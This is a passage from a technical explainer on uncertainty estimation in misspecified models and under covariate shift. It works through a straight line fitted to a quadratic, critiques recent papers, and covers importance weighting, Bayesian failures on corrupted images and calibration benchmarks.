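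The model with a weight of 5 is the best in its class only because it fits the data better than the others do. A posterior probability close to 1 therefore shows that a setting of the weights fits better than the alternatives in the class, but it is no evidence that the setting fits well.

Two or more weights can also be equally good. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model ends up within a set that may contain several points, and that it need not settle down inside that set. If the kiosk's true figure is 5.5 cones per degree, the weights 5 and 6 are tied. Each day's sales shift the odds between them at random, and these shifts accumulate, so the posterior does not approach 50–50. After 100 days, the logarithm of the odds has a standard deviation of 20, so the owner will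 probably be almost certain of one weight, and given enough time will become almost certain of the other.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that the best-fitting setting of a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, but the standard statistical tests are no longer valid. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes the whole posterior. When the number of records $N$ is large, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, centred on the best-fitting setting, with covariance $V^{-1}/N$. The matrix $V$ is the curvature of the divergence from the truth at the best-in-class model.

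Over repeated datasets, however, the best-fitting setting varies with covariance

$$\frac{1}{N}\,V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from record to record. If the model is correct, $\Lambda$ equals $V$ and the two covariances agree. If it is wrong, they generally differ, and a credible interval (a range with a stated posterior probability) can have the wrong width even as an interval for the best-in-class weight.

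Mis-specification can make a credible interval too narrow or too wide. Suppose the kiosk's owner assumes a daily scatter of 10 cones when it is really 20. With many records, a 95 per cent credible interval for the weight will contain the best-in-class value only 67 per cent of the time. If the real scatter is 5 cones, the interval will contain it 99.99 per cent of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart show with a similar example that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

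These theorems do not fully cover neural networks. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires a smooth model with a single best parameter setting, and a network has many equivalent ones. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the smoothness conditions but requires a log-likelihood that is concave in the weights, which rules out most networks. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proves that the variational posterior centres on the same best-in-class value as the exact posterior, but under conditions that networks may not meet.

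There are also known exceptions. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) discusses a finding by Grünwald and van Ommen that an average of several members of a wrong class can be closer to the truth than any single member. In such cases the posterior may fail to concentrate on the best member, which is one reason for proposals to give the likelihood less weight in Bayes' rule. It is therefore reasonable to expect neural networks to converge to the best-in-class model, but this has not been proven.

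### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows the size of each effect. The true relationship is $y = x^2$ plus noise with a variance of 0.01, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is a straight line with constant noise. It learns its slope, intercept and noise variance from the data.

The best slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also match the average outcome of 1/3 at the average input of 1/2, so the intercept is −1/6. The line therefore tends to $x - 1/6$, and its bias at $x$ is

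$$x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The line is 0.167 too low at both ends and 0.083 too high in the middle. The squared bias averages $1/180 \approx 0.0056$, and the learned noise variance tends to $0.01 + 0.0056 = 0.0156$.

With $N$ points, the variance of the line's height at $x$ is approximately

$$\frac{0.0156}{N}\Big(1 + 12\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big)$$

At $x = 0$ the bracket equals 4, so with 1,000 points the model uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 0.008. The actual error is 0.167, about 21 times as large. With a million points the model uncertainty would fall to 0.00025, but the error would stay the same.

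The 95 per cent credible interval for the line's height at $x = 0$ runs from about −0.182 to −0.151. Kleijn and van der Vaart's formula implies that such intervals contain the best line's height about 93 per cent of the time, close to the nominal 95. They almost never contain the true mean, which is 0, so in this example the error in the interval's location matters far more than the error in its width.

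Adding an $x^2$ term makes the model correct. The table compares the two models when both have learned from 1,000 points.

| | Straight line | Line plus $x^2$ term |
|---|---|---|
| Bias at $x = 0$ | 0.167 | 0 |
| Model uncertainty at $x = 0$ (standard deviation) | 0.0079 | 0.0095 |
| Learned noise variance | 0.0156 | 0.0100 |
| Coverage of the 95% prediction interval at $x = 0$ | 78% | 95% |

The correct model has the higher model uncertainty, because the same data have to determine three coefficients instead of two. Anyone who chose the model with the lower model uncertainty would pick the wrong one.

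Coverage over the whole range would not reveal the problem either. The line's 95 per cent prediction interval extends about 0.245 on each side. It contains 78 per cent of outcomes at the two ends, 95 per cent in the middle, and nearly 99 per cent where the line crosses the curve. The average is 95 per cent. The inflated noise estimate makes the intervals too wide in some places and leaves them too narrow in others, and the errors happen to cancel almost exactly. (They no longer cancel outside the range from 0 to 1, where the bias grows quickly.)

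Kato and colleagues warn that changing the model class can also make mis-specification worse. Replacing the line with a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{x}$, which has just as many coefficients, raises the average squared bias from 0.0056 to 0.0163. A new class that contains the old one avoids this risk, since its best member is at least as good, but it usually has higher model uncertainty. Kato and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and say that nobody yet knows how to estimate the two reliably in practice.

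### Why bias turns up as noise

The learned noise variance in this example is the sum of the true noise and the average squared bias. The same happens in any network with a variance output. Let the true mean at an input be $f$, the predicted mean $\hat f$, and the outcome $y = f + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The squared residual is

$$(y - \hat f)^2 = (f - \hat f)^2 + 2(f - \hat f)\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

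For a fixed prediction, the middle term averages to zero, and the average of the last term is $\sigma^2$. So

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2$$

As shown earlier, training on the likelihood sets the variance to the average squared residual. With enough data, the learned variance therefore approaches the true noise variance plus the squared bias. If the model assumes constant noise, the squared bias is averaged over the inputs.

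Jiménez and colleagues rely on this result, but their main text appears to misstate it. It gives the learned variance as $\mathbb{E}[(y - \hat f)^2] + \sigma^2$, which counts the noise twice. This formula would give $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ for a perfect prediction, and 0.0256 instead of 0.0156 for the straight line. Their appendix has the correct formula, and the argument does not depend on the mistake.

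The beta-weighted loss of Seitzer and colleagues may help a network find a better fit, but it doesn't change the target for the variance, so the noise estimate still includes any remaining bias.

This result qualifies the earlier example of four networks with means of 9, 10, 11 and 10, where the true mean was 14, the true noise variance was 4 and the squared bias of 16 was missing from the total. Had each network learned its variance from plenty of records at that input, the four noise estimates would have been 29, 20, 13 and 20, with an average of 20.5. Adding the model uncertainty of 0.5 gives a total of 21, close to the true expected squared error of 20. (It is slightly too high because the disagreement between the networks now counts in both terms.)

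When training data are plentiful, a network with a variance output can get the total uncertainty about right even if its mean is wrong, but it counts the error in the mean as noise. This makes all of the expected error look irreducible, when a better model would remove four-fifths of it. In the straight-line example, a variance output fitted around the same line would tend to 0.038 at $x = 0$, nearly four times the true noise. Someone who saw this figure might look for a new input to measure, although the existing input already contains all the information needed.

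### The claim of incompleteness

Jiménez and colleagues call the standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete" because they omit bias and, as the comparison of ensembles with repeated datasets suggested, part of the variance. A trained network's expected squared error, averaged over datasets and random starts, is the sum of the true noise, the squared bias and the variance of its predictions. Bayesian networks and ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from the variance alone.

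On an artificial curve used by Jiménez and colleagues, a deep ensemble failed to follow the rapid oscillations on the left, where there is almost no noise. Its noise estimate there was far too high, and its model uncertainty was low even though the predictions were clearly wrong. With more data, the model uncertainty fell further and the noise estimate there remained too high. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the networks fitted the oscillations as noise because the outcomes lay roughly symmetrically around the learned mean.

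The paper reports that the bias is often larger than the model uncertainty, but its table gives the bias as a difference and the model uncertainty as a variance. Taking the square root of the variance puts both in the same units.

| Method | Bias, 100 records | Model uncertainty, 100 records | Bias, 500 records | Model uncertainty, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
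| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.125 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
| Variational inference | 0.127 | 0.281 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.133 | 2.052 | 0.115 | 0.698 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.179 | 1.460 | 0.129 | 0.615 |

The claim holds for both ensembles and for dropout, whose bias was 1.3 to 2 times the model uncertainty. It does not hold for the Laplace approximation or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, though their very high figures probably result from poor approximations to the posterior.

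The experiment also provides little evidence about mis-specification in the statisticians' sense. The networks had four hidden layers of 100 units each, which is probably enough to represent the curve, and Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to regularisation. More data reduced the average bias of every method. The straight-line example is better evidence that bias can persist however much data is added, because it requires no assumption about how training went.

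On the taxi data, the effect was small on average. The true noise in trip durations is unknown, so Jiménez and colleagues used the estimate from five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips as a reference. A deep ensemble trained on one per cent of the trips gave an average noise variance of 0.1222, which differed from the reference by 0.0004. The gap was larger on the trips where the predictions were least accurate. But any bias that both sets of networks shared would not show up in this comparison.

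For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, combining several methods, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. The last recommendation seems unsafe as a general rule, because the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave estimates far above the reference variance on the artificial curve.

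The word "fundamentally" is justified for any estimate that uses only the spread of a model's predictions. It would be too strong for uncertainty estimation in general, because repeated measurements at the same input can separate bias from noise. A hundred measurements at $x = 0$ would average about 0, give or take 0.01, which would show that the line's prediction of −0.167 is biased. Most datasets have only one outcome per input, so separating bias from noise depends on assumptions about how smooth the true curve is.

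### Hoarau's reply

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) considers yes-or-no outcomes and argues that users can still check whether a model's uncertainty is trustworthy. For each input, a Bayesian network or an ensemble gives a distribution of probabilities of "yes", one from each sampled network. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of "yes" outcomes equals the mean of that distribution.

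Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration, which depends only on the mean prediction. Suppose a model's networks give an average probability of illness of 0.6 for patients in two equally large groups, but agree closely about the first group and disagree widely about the second. If 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second turn out to be ill, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 60 per cent are ill overall. It is not epistemically calibrated, because neither group's rate of illness matches its forecast.

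Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its distribution carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. By the definition of epistemic calibration, the share of "yes" outcomes depends on the distribution only through its mean, so also knowing the variance cannot change that share. The spread therefore cannot encode the model's bias, which agrees with Jiménez and colleagues.

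A second result links the definition to squared errors. Let $q$ be the actual share of "yes" outcomes in a group, and $\phi$ the probability from one sampled network, with mean $\bar\phi$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - \phi)^2\big] = (q - \bar\phi)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

The average squared error of the sampled networks equals their variance exactly when $q = \bar\phi$. Hoarau measures the expected epistemic calibration error by averaging the gap between this error and the variance over groups of similar predictions.

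Subtracting the variance from both sides of the same formula leaves only $(q - \bar\phi)^2$, so the ideal version of the measure does not depend on whether the spread is right. If half of all cases are "yes", a model that always gives 0.5 with no spread passes the test, and so does a model in which half the networks always give 0 and the other half always give 1. The criterion is a useful test of the mean within groups that the spread helps to define, but it does not establish that the reported model uncertainty has the right size.

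The two papers define bias differently, and Hoarau calls them "not contradictory but rather complementary". A mis-specified model can be epistemically calibrated. Suppose that it rains with probability 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the rest, and that the pressure reading shows which kind of day it is. A model that ignores the reading and always forecasts 0.5 is epistemically calibrated, because it rains on half of the days that receive this forecast. Jiménez and colleagues compare each forecast with the true probability given the input, so by their definition every forecast is wrong by 0.3.

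In a simple test with two overlapping clusters of points, Hoarau found that most Bayesian methods and ensembles had small errors. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect. It assumes a straight boundary between the classes, and the best boundary in this test was straight. A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) did worst, though its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50.

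A harder test used CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten separate tasks such as telling ships from everything else. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, a variant that switches off individual weights instead of units, did well. Among the methods Hoarau designed the measure for, the random forest again had the highest average error and Bayesian logistic regression had the second highest. Hoarau attributes the regression's error to its straight boundaries, which do not suit complex images.

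The individual results do not fit that explanation well. The error of Bayesian logistic regression was 0.24 for trucks and 0.00, to two decimal places, for each of the other nine tasks. Straight boundaries are presumably wrong for cats and frogs as well, so a failure of training on the truck task seems more likely. The model was almost certainly mis-specified for the other nine tasks, yet it passed the test on them. The test also requires labelled outcomes from the population in which the model will be used, since the shares of "yes" outcomes may differ in another population.

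## Why a wrong model does most harm when test data shift

A wrong model can still forecast well on inputs like those in the training data, because training keeps its average error there small. Its errors on other inputs may be large. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use but the relationship of outcome to input does not. For the ice-cream kiosk, a summer with more days at 36 °C is a covariate shift if sales at any given temperature vary as they did before.

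### Shimodaira's argument

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that covariate shift calls for a correction if the model is wrong, but not if it is right. Let $K_w(x)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence at input $x$ between the true distribution of outcomes and the forecast from weights $w$. Maximum likelihood training picks the weights that make the training outcomes most probable. With unlimited data, these are the weights that minimise

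$$\int K_w(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ is the density of the training inputs. The user wants the weights that minimise the same average with $p_{\text{test}}$, the density of the test inputs.

If the model class contains the true distribution of outputs given inputs, some setting of the weights has zero divergence from it at every input. Divergence is never negative, so this setting minimizes the average divergence under any distribution of inputs.

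If the model class doesn't contain the true distribution, no setting of the weights matches that distribution at every input. Reducing the error at some inputs usually increases it at others, and errors count most where inputs are densest. The best model in the class therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed. When the test inputs shift, training still finds the best model for the training inputs, and more training data only bring the weights, or a Bayesian network's posterior, closer to that model.

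Shimodaira compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of it, and only in the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, went further. They proved that if the model is correct and there are enough data, no method of any kind can beat the worst-case test error of maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. That error is proportional to

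$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T\,I_S^{-1}\big)}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $I_S$ measures how much a typical training record reveals about each weight, and $I_T$ measures how much errors in the weights matter at the test inputs. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of weights.

They prove that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong weights when the model is wrong, regardless of the amount of data. They argue that large modern models are close enough to correct that the favourable result applies. But their proof also assumes that $I_S$ is invertible, which is often false for neural networks.

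### The straight line outside its range

The straight-line example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. On training inputs between 0 and 1, the best line for $y = x^2$ was $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, with an average squared bias of 1/180.

Now let the test inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2. The best line for that range is $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$, which also has an average squared bias of 1/180. A straight line is therefore as good a model for the new range as for the old one, but it has to be a different line. The squared bias of the old line on the new range averages

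$$\int_1^2 \big(x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}\big)^2\,dx \approx 1.34$$

which is 241 times as large. The table compares the line with the correct quadratic model at $x = 2$, where the true mean is 4. Both models have learned from 1,000 records between 0 and 1.

| | Straight line | Line plus $x^2$ term |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the mean prediction at $x = 2$ | 2.17 | 0.09 |
| Model uncertainty at $x = 2$ (standard deviation) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
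| Total standard deviation at $x = 2$ | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Mean squared error of the mean prediction from 1 to 2 | 1.34 | 0.0026 |

The two models have almost the same total uncertainty, although one is wrong by 2.17 and the other by about 0.09. The line's 95 per cent prediction interval at $x = 2$ runs from about 1.59 to 2.08, while nearly all outcomes lie between 3.8 and 4.2. Within the training range, the inflated noise estimate kept the line's average coverage at 95 per cent. At $x = 2$, the same estimate is far too small to account for the line's error, because it was estimated from errors of at most 0.17.

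The shift also makes the correct model, the quadratic, less accurate. The trace in Ge and colleagues' formula rises from 3 to 255, so the quadratic's mean squared error is 85 times what it was in the training range. But its model uncertainty, measured as a variance, rises by the same factor, and both fall as records accumulate. With 100,000 records, the quadratic's typical error at $x = 2$ would be 0.009. The line would still be wrong by 2.17 there, but its model uncertainty would have shrunk to 0.002.

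Even a correct model can have low model uncertainty on an input unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses this point to argue against detecting unusual inputs by their model uncertainty. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and model uncertainty falls, even on inputs that remain just as unusual.

Even a flexible network that fits the training range perfectly can be wrong outside it. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The function such a network computes is made of straight pieces, so it becomes a straight line far enough from the data, whatever curve it follows within the training range. If it tracks $x^2$ up to $x = 1$ and then continues with a slope of 2, it predicts 3 at $x = 2$ instead of 4.

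In classification, the straight line is the score that the network converts into a probability. A score of 2 gives a probability of 88 per cent, and a score of 20 gives near certainty, so confidence can grow with distance from the data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested binary classifiers and found that all the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities for data unlike the training set, while two more flexible Bayesian methods, which are not networks, gave probabilities around 0.5.

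### Importance weighting

Shimodaira's remedy is to give each training record a weight, here meaning its share in the loss and not a setting of the network. The weight is the density ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Multiplying the loss at $x$ by $r(x)$ and averaging over the training inputs gives the average loss over the test inputs, because $p_{\text{train}}$ cancels. This method, importance weighting, needs a sample of test inputs but not their outcomes.

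Weighting works well if the test inputs lie inside the training range. Suppose they fall evenly between 0.5 and 1. The ratio is then 2 for training records in that half and 0 for the rest. Weighted training gives the line $1.5x - \tfrac{13}{24}$, whose average squared bias over that half is 1/2,880, a sixteenth of the unweighted line's.

The same weighting doubles the quadratic model's mean squared error, from 0.00003 to 0.00006, because it discards half the records. Shimodaira proved more generally that, with unlimited data, the density ratio is the best weight for a wrong model and equal weights are best for a correct one. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two.

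Importance weighting fails completely for test inputs between 1 and 2. The ratio is zero at every training record, so every line has a weighted loss of zero and the data cannot be used to choose between them. The standard theorems exclude this case by assumption. Ge and colleagues, for example, require an upper limit on the ratio.

A slight overlap is hardly better. If one training record in a thousand came from the new range, each such record would have a weight of 1,000. A dataset of 1,000 records would contain about one of them, and a single point cannot determine a line. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, address this by training several models with different degrees of weighting and averaging their predictions. They prove that, for wrong models and large samples, this average is as good as the best possible average of those models. *Latent-Space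 Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the ratio from a learned summary of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. This averages the weights of inputs that share a summary, which makes the weights less extreme. Under the paper's conditions, which allow for a wrong model, this lowers the expected test error once the sample is large enough.

In practice, the density ratio is also unknown. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, note that errors in the estimated ratio carry over into the fitted model. They add a separate, flexible estimate of the expected outcome, and their method converges to the right answer if either estimate does. Outside the training range, neither estimate can converge, because the training data contain no outcomes there.

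For large networks, weighting may make little difference. If a network fits every training record exactly, every loss is already zero, whatever its weight. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training but hardly at all once it had separated the classes. The 2023 paper's own theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, whose model class can range from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the true curve lies outside the class, as can happen when it has a jump and the class contains only smooth curves, the fitted curve converges to a limit that depends on the weighting, even for very flexible classes. Greater flexibility reduces the problem by bringing the best model in the class closer to the truth,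 but doesn't eliminate it.

### Dead pixels

Covariate shift can also harm the predictions of a Bayesian network whose model class is adequate. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared Bayesian networks, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with ordinary networks trained to a peak of the same posterior. With a 20-layer network, the Bayesian version was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but on the most heavily pixelated photographs its accuracy was 44 per cent, against 69 per cent for the ordinary network. The ordinary network belonged to the same model class, so the class did contain a reasonable solution.

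Their explanation is easiest to follow for handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and zero times any weight is zero, so the weights of these "dead" pixels have no effect on the fit. If the prior treats such a weight, $w_i$, as independent of the others, $w_{\text{rest}}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_i, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w_i)\,p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)$$

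The posterior for $w_i$ equals its prior, however many images the dataset contains. Ordinary training instead sets the weight to the prior's most probable value, which is usually zero.

Suppose a fault then gives 100 dead pixels a value of 1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. In every sampled network, this adds a random amount to the input of each first-layer unit, with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. These additions would cancel out in the averaged prediction if the network were linear in its weights, but a ReLU unit prevents this by setting negative inputs to zero. A unit whose input was 0 on the clean image now outputs zero in half of the sampled networks and a positive number in the rest, with an overall average of 0.4. The ordinary network is unaffected because its weights on those pixels are zero.

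The same applies to any combination of inputs that is constant in training. If two inputs are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the difference keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues checked this on the handwritten digits and found that the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly in directions where the training images hardly varied. Adding noise to test images in the 50 directions of least variation harmed the Bayesian network but not the ordinary one. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation harmed both about equally.

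This explains why random noise, which disturbs almost every such combination, did more damage than rotating or shifting the image. One Bayesian network also did no better than random guessing on digits with added fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, which pushes the undetermined weights towards zero. Monte Carlo dropout also stays close to a solution that ordinary training would find. An approximation can therefore do better under shift because it is less faithful to the posterior, so good results under shift are not evidence that it approximates the posterior accurately.

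This failure should be easier to notice than the straight line's, because sampled networks with different random weights on the newly lit pixels ought to disagree, which would raise the model uncertainty. Unlike the straight line's posterior, which is confident and wrong, this posterior correctly represents what the data leave undetermined, but averaging over it gives poor predictions. Ge and colleagues' favourable theorem doesn't apply, because dead pixels make $I_S$ singular.

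### Which prior for the undetermined weights?

Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is a prior that keeps undetermined weights small. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights of each unit have the prior

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\varepsilon$. This brought Bayesian networks close to deep ensembles on many corrupted images. It helped little with convolutional networks on handwritten digits, for which the researchers designed a second prior that constrains the sum of the weights. They concede that the priors do not entirely solve the problem. On photographs with altered contrast, for instance, the Bayesian network was still less accurate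 than the ordinary one.

The covariance prior assumes that an input which never varied in training does not matter. That is true of the corner pixels of digit images. But air temperature, which was constant in every record of the ship's propulsion data described earlier, would probably affect the outcome if it changed. A prior that shrinks the weight on air temperature to zero would make the model confident at new temperatures, where it has no evidence.

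Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, take the opposite view and want uncertainty to rise when such inputs start to vary. Their example is a classifier with two inputs, one of which always equals ½ in training. The data then determine the sum of the intercept and half of that input's coefficient, but not the two values separately. They make the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs, so the range of plausible weights can change when an unfamiliar input arrives.

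They overstate the case when they motivate this by saying that a new input does not affect the predictive uncertainty of an ordinary Bayesian model. The input leaves the posterior unchanged, but the uncertainty of the prediction still depends on the input. If the intercept and the coefficient have independent standard normal priors, then with plenty of data the score in their example has a standard deviation of about 0.9 times the distance of the input from ½. The exact posterior therefore already provides a warning, because uncertainty grows as the input moves away from ½, though a poor approximation might not show this growth.

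To train their method without data from the new conditions, they draw many small random samples from the training set. Some of these differ from the full set by chance, which simulates a shift. In a simulation with training inputs from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1, their method was the only one of four to learn how the noise grew with the input. It also had the highest accuracy in six tests on photographs, but the training sets for those tests already contained 10 per cent of images from the new conditions. Accuracy is also weak evidence of how well a method estimates uncertainty.

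An earlier proposal changes the training noise instead of the prior. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, multiply the output of each hidden unit by a random number and learn a single value for every weight. The random numbers act like corruptions of the input, so the network learns to tolerate corrupted inputs. Of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the one with more variable random numbers made better probability forecasts at every level of corruption. Such a network presumably tolerates only corruptions that resemble the simulated ones.

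*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weights that follow their prior grows with the size of the network. In its simplest example, the output is $x$ times the sum of $M$ products of two weights each. The data can determine only that sum, and as $M$ grows, the spread of each weight approaches its prior spread. This redundancy is harmless under shift, because different weights with the same sum of products give the same prediction at every input. With dead pixels, different weights give the same predictions on the training inputs but different predictions elsewhere, which makes dead pixels dangerous under shift.

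A doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), measures uncertainty by such disagreement. It separates the directions in which the weights can move into those that change the predictions on the training data and those that, for small movements, do not. Its posterior has zero variance in the directions that change these predictions and a variance of one in the others. The more these other movements alter the prediction for an input, the more uncertain that prediction is. A lit corner pixel would therefore produce high uncertainty. The straight line would produce none, because the training data fully determine its two coefficients. Methods of this kind therefore address undetermined weights but do not address mis-specification.

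### When the relationship itself changes

So far we have assumed that the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. That assumption failed when a rival opened across the road from the kiosk and average sales fell from 5 cones per degree to 3. The weather did not change, so the density ratio is 1 at every temperature and importance weighting has no effect on the model. A measure of how unusual the inputs are would not detect the shift either.

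No method can detect such a change from unlabelled inputs alone. Two towns could have the same sales records and the same weather this summer, even though a rival has opened in only one of them. A method that uses only the old records and the new temperatures has the same data for both towns, so it must give both the same forecasts.

If the user can assume that only the proportions of the categories have changed, and that the inputs within each category look as they did before, the user can estimate the new proportions from the new inputs. Otherwise the user needs new outcomes. The kiosk's owner would need very few, because the average shortfall on a 30 °C day is six times the daily scatter. If sales fell only from 5 cones per degree to 4.8, the owner would need about eleven such days for the average shortfall to reach two standard errors.

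An input can also become less informative. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this case from covariate shift. Suppose the courier from the section on noise relies on a rain sensor, and the sensor gets stuck on "dry". The model forecasts 30 minutes with a variance of 1, but deliveries under a "dry" reading now average 33 minutes with a variance of 10. Both the mean and the inherent noise have changed, and the old data reflect neither change.

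*Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2026) derives a bound on forecast error that covers changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs as well as changes in the inputs. The paper measures error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance from the forecast to the new task's distribution is at most the sum of three distances: from the forecast to the best model in the class, from that model to the distribution of the training data, and from the training distribution to that of the new task. These correspond, in order, to scarce data, a restricted model class and distribution shift. The bound also includes a margin to allow for the new task being a random draw.

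In their example, a hospital can train on plentiful records from elsewhere or on a few of its own. Using the plentiful records reduces the error from having too little data but increases the error from distribution shift. This framing is helpful, but calculating the bound requires knowing how far the new distribution is from the old one.

The bound can also be too loose to distinguish a right model from a wrong one. If the distributions cover inputs and outcomes together, the total variation distance between data from the ranges 0–1 and 1–2 is 1, the maximum. The bound then allows any error for both the quadratic and the straight line. Adding the sources of error also hides how they interact here, since restricting the model to a straight line does harm mainly when the data shift.

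### Tests under shift

The best-known test of uncertainty estimates under shift is the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who applied several methods to increasingly corrupted test data. They measured the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a group of predictions with 90 per cent confidence is right 70 per cent of the time, its gap is 0.2. According to Valdenegro-Toro's summary, calibration error increased with the severity of the corruption for every type of method, but least for ensembles.

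Recent tests give much the same ranking. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest level of corruption. A deep ensemble was the best of the four methods, but it was right only 57.5 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.206. Even the best of several methods may therefore not give usable probabilities.

Pre-training on a large collection of images seems to help. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that the calibration error of deep ensembles trained from scratch rose above 16 per cent on corrupted images. Ensembles built on a pre-trained vision transformer had an error of 1 to 2 per cent on another corrupted dataset, where a single network's error rose from 4 to 10 per cent. The two tests used different images as well as different networks,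 so pre-training may not account for all of the difference.

Correcting the probabilities after training helps little. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant, chosen to give good calibration on held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. The constant was chosen using clear images, so it didn't account for cloud. Ensembles helped somewhat, and an output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence.

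Artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to the shifts that occur in practice. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) studied natural shifts in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two kinds of network to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, and tested them on five groups of animals that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. The table gives the Brier score, multiplied by 100, for some of their methods. This score is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

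| Method | U-Sleep network, familiar mice | U-Sleep network, shifted groups | CNN-GRU network, familiar mice | CNN-GRU network, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 9.4 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 | 21.0 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | 9.4 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Variational inference | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Langevin sampling | 7.2 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 19.7 |
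| Deep ensemble | 7.0 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 18.7 |

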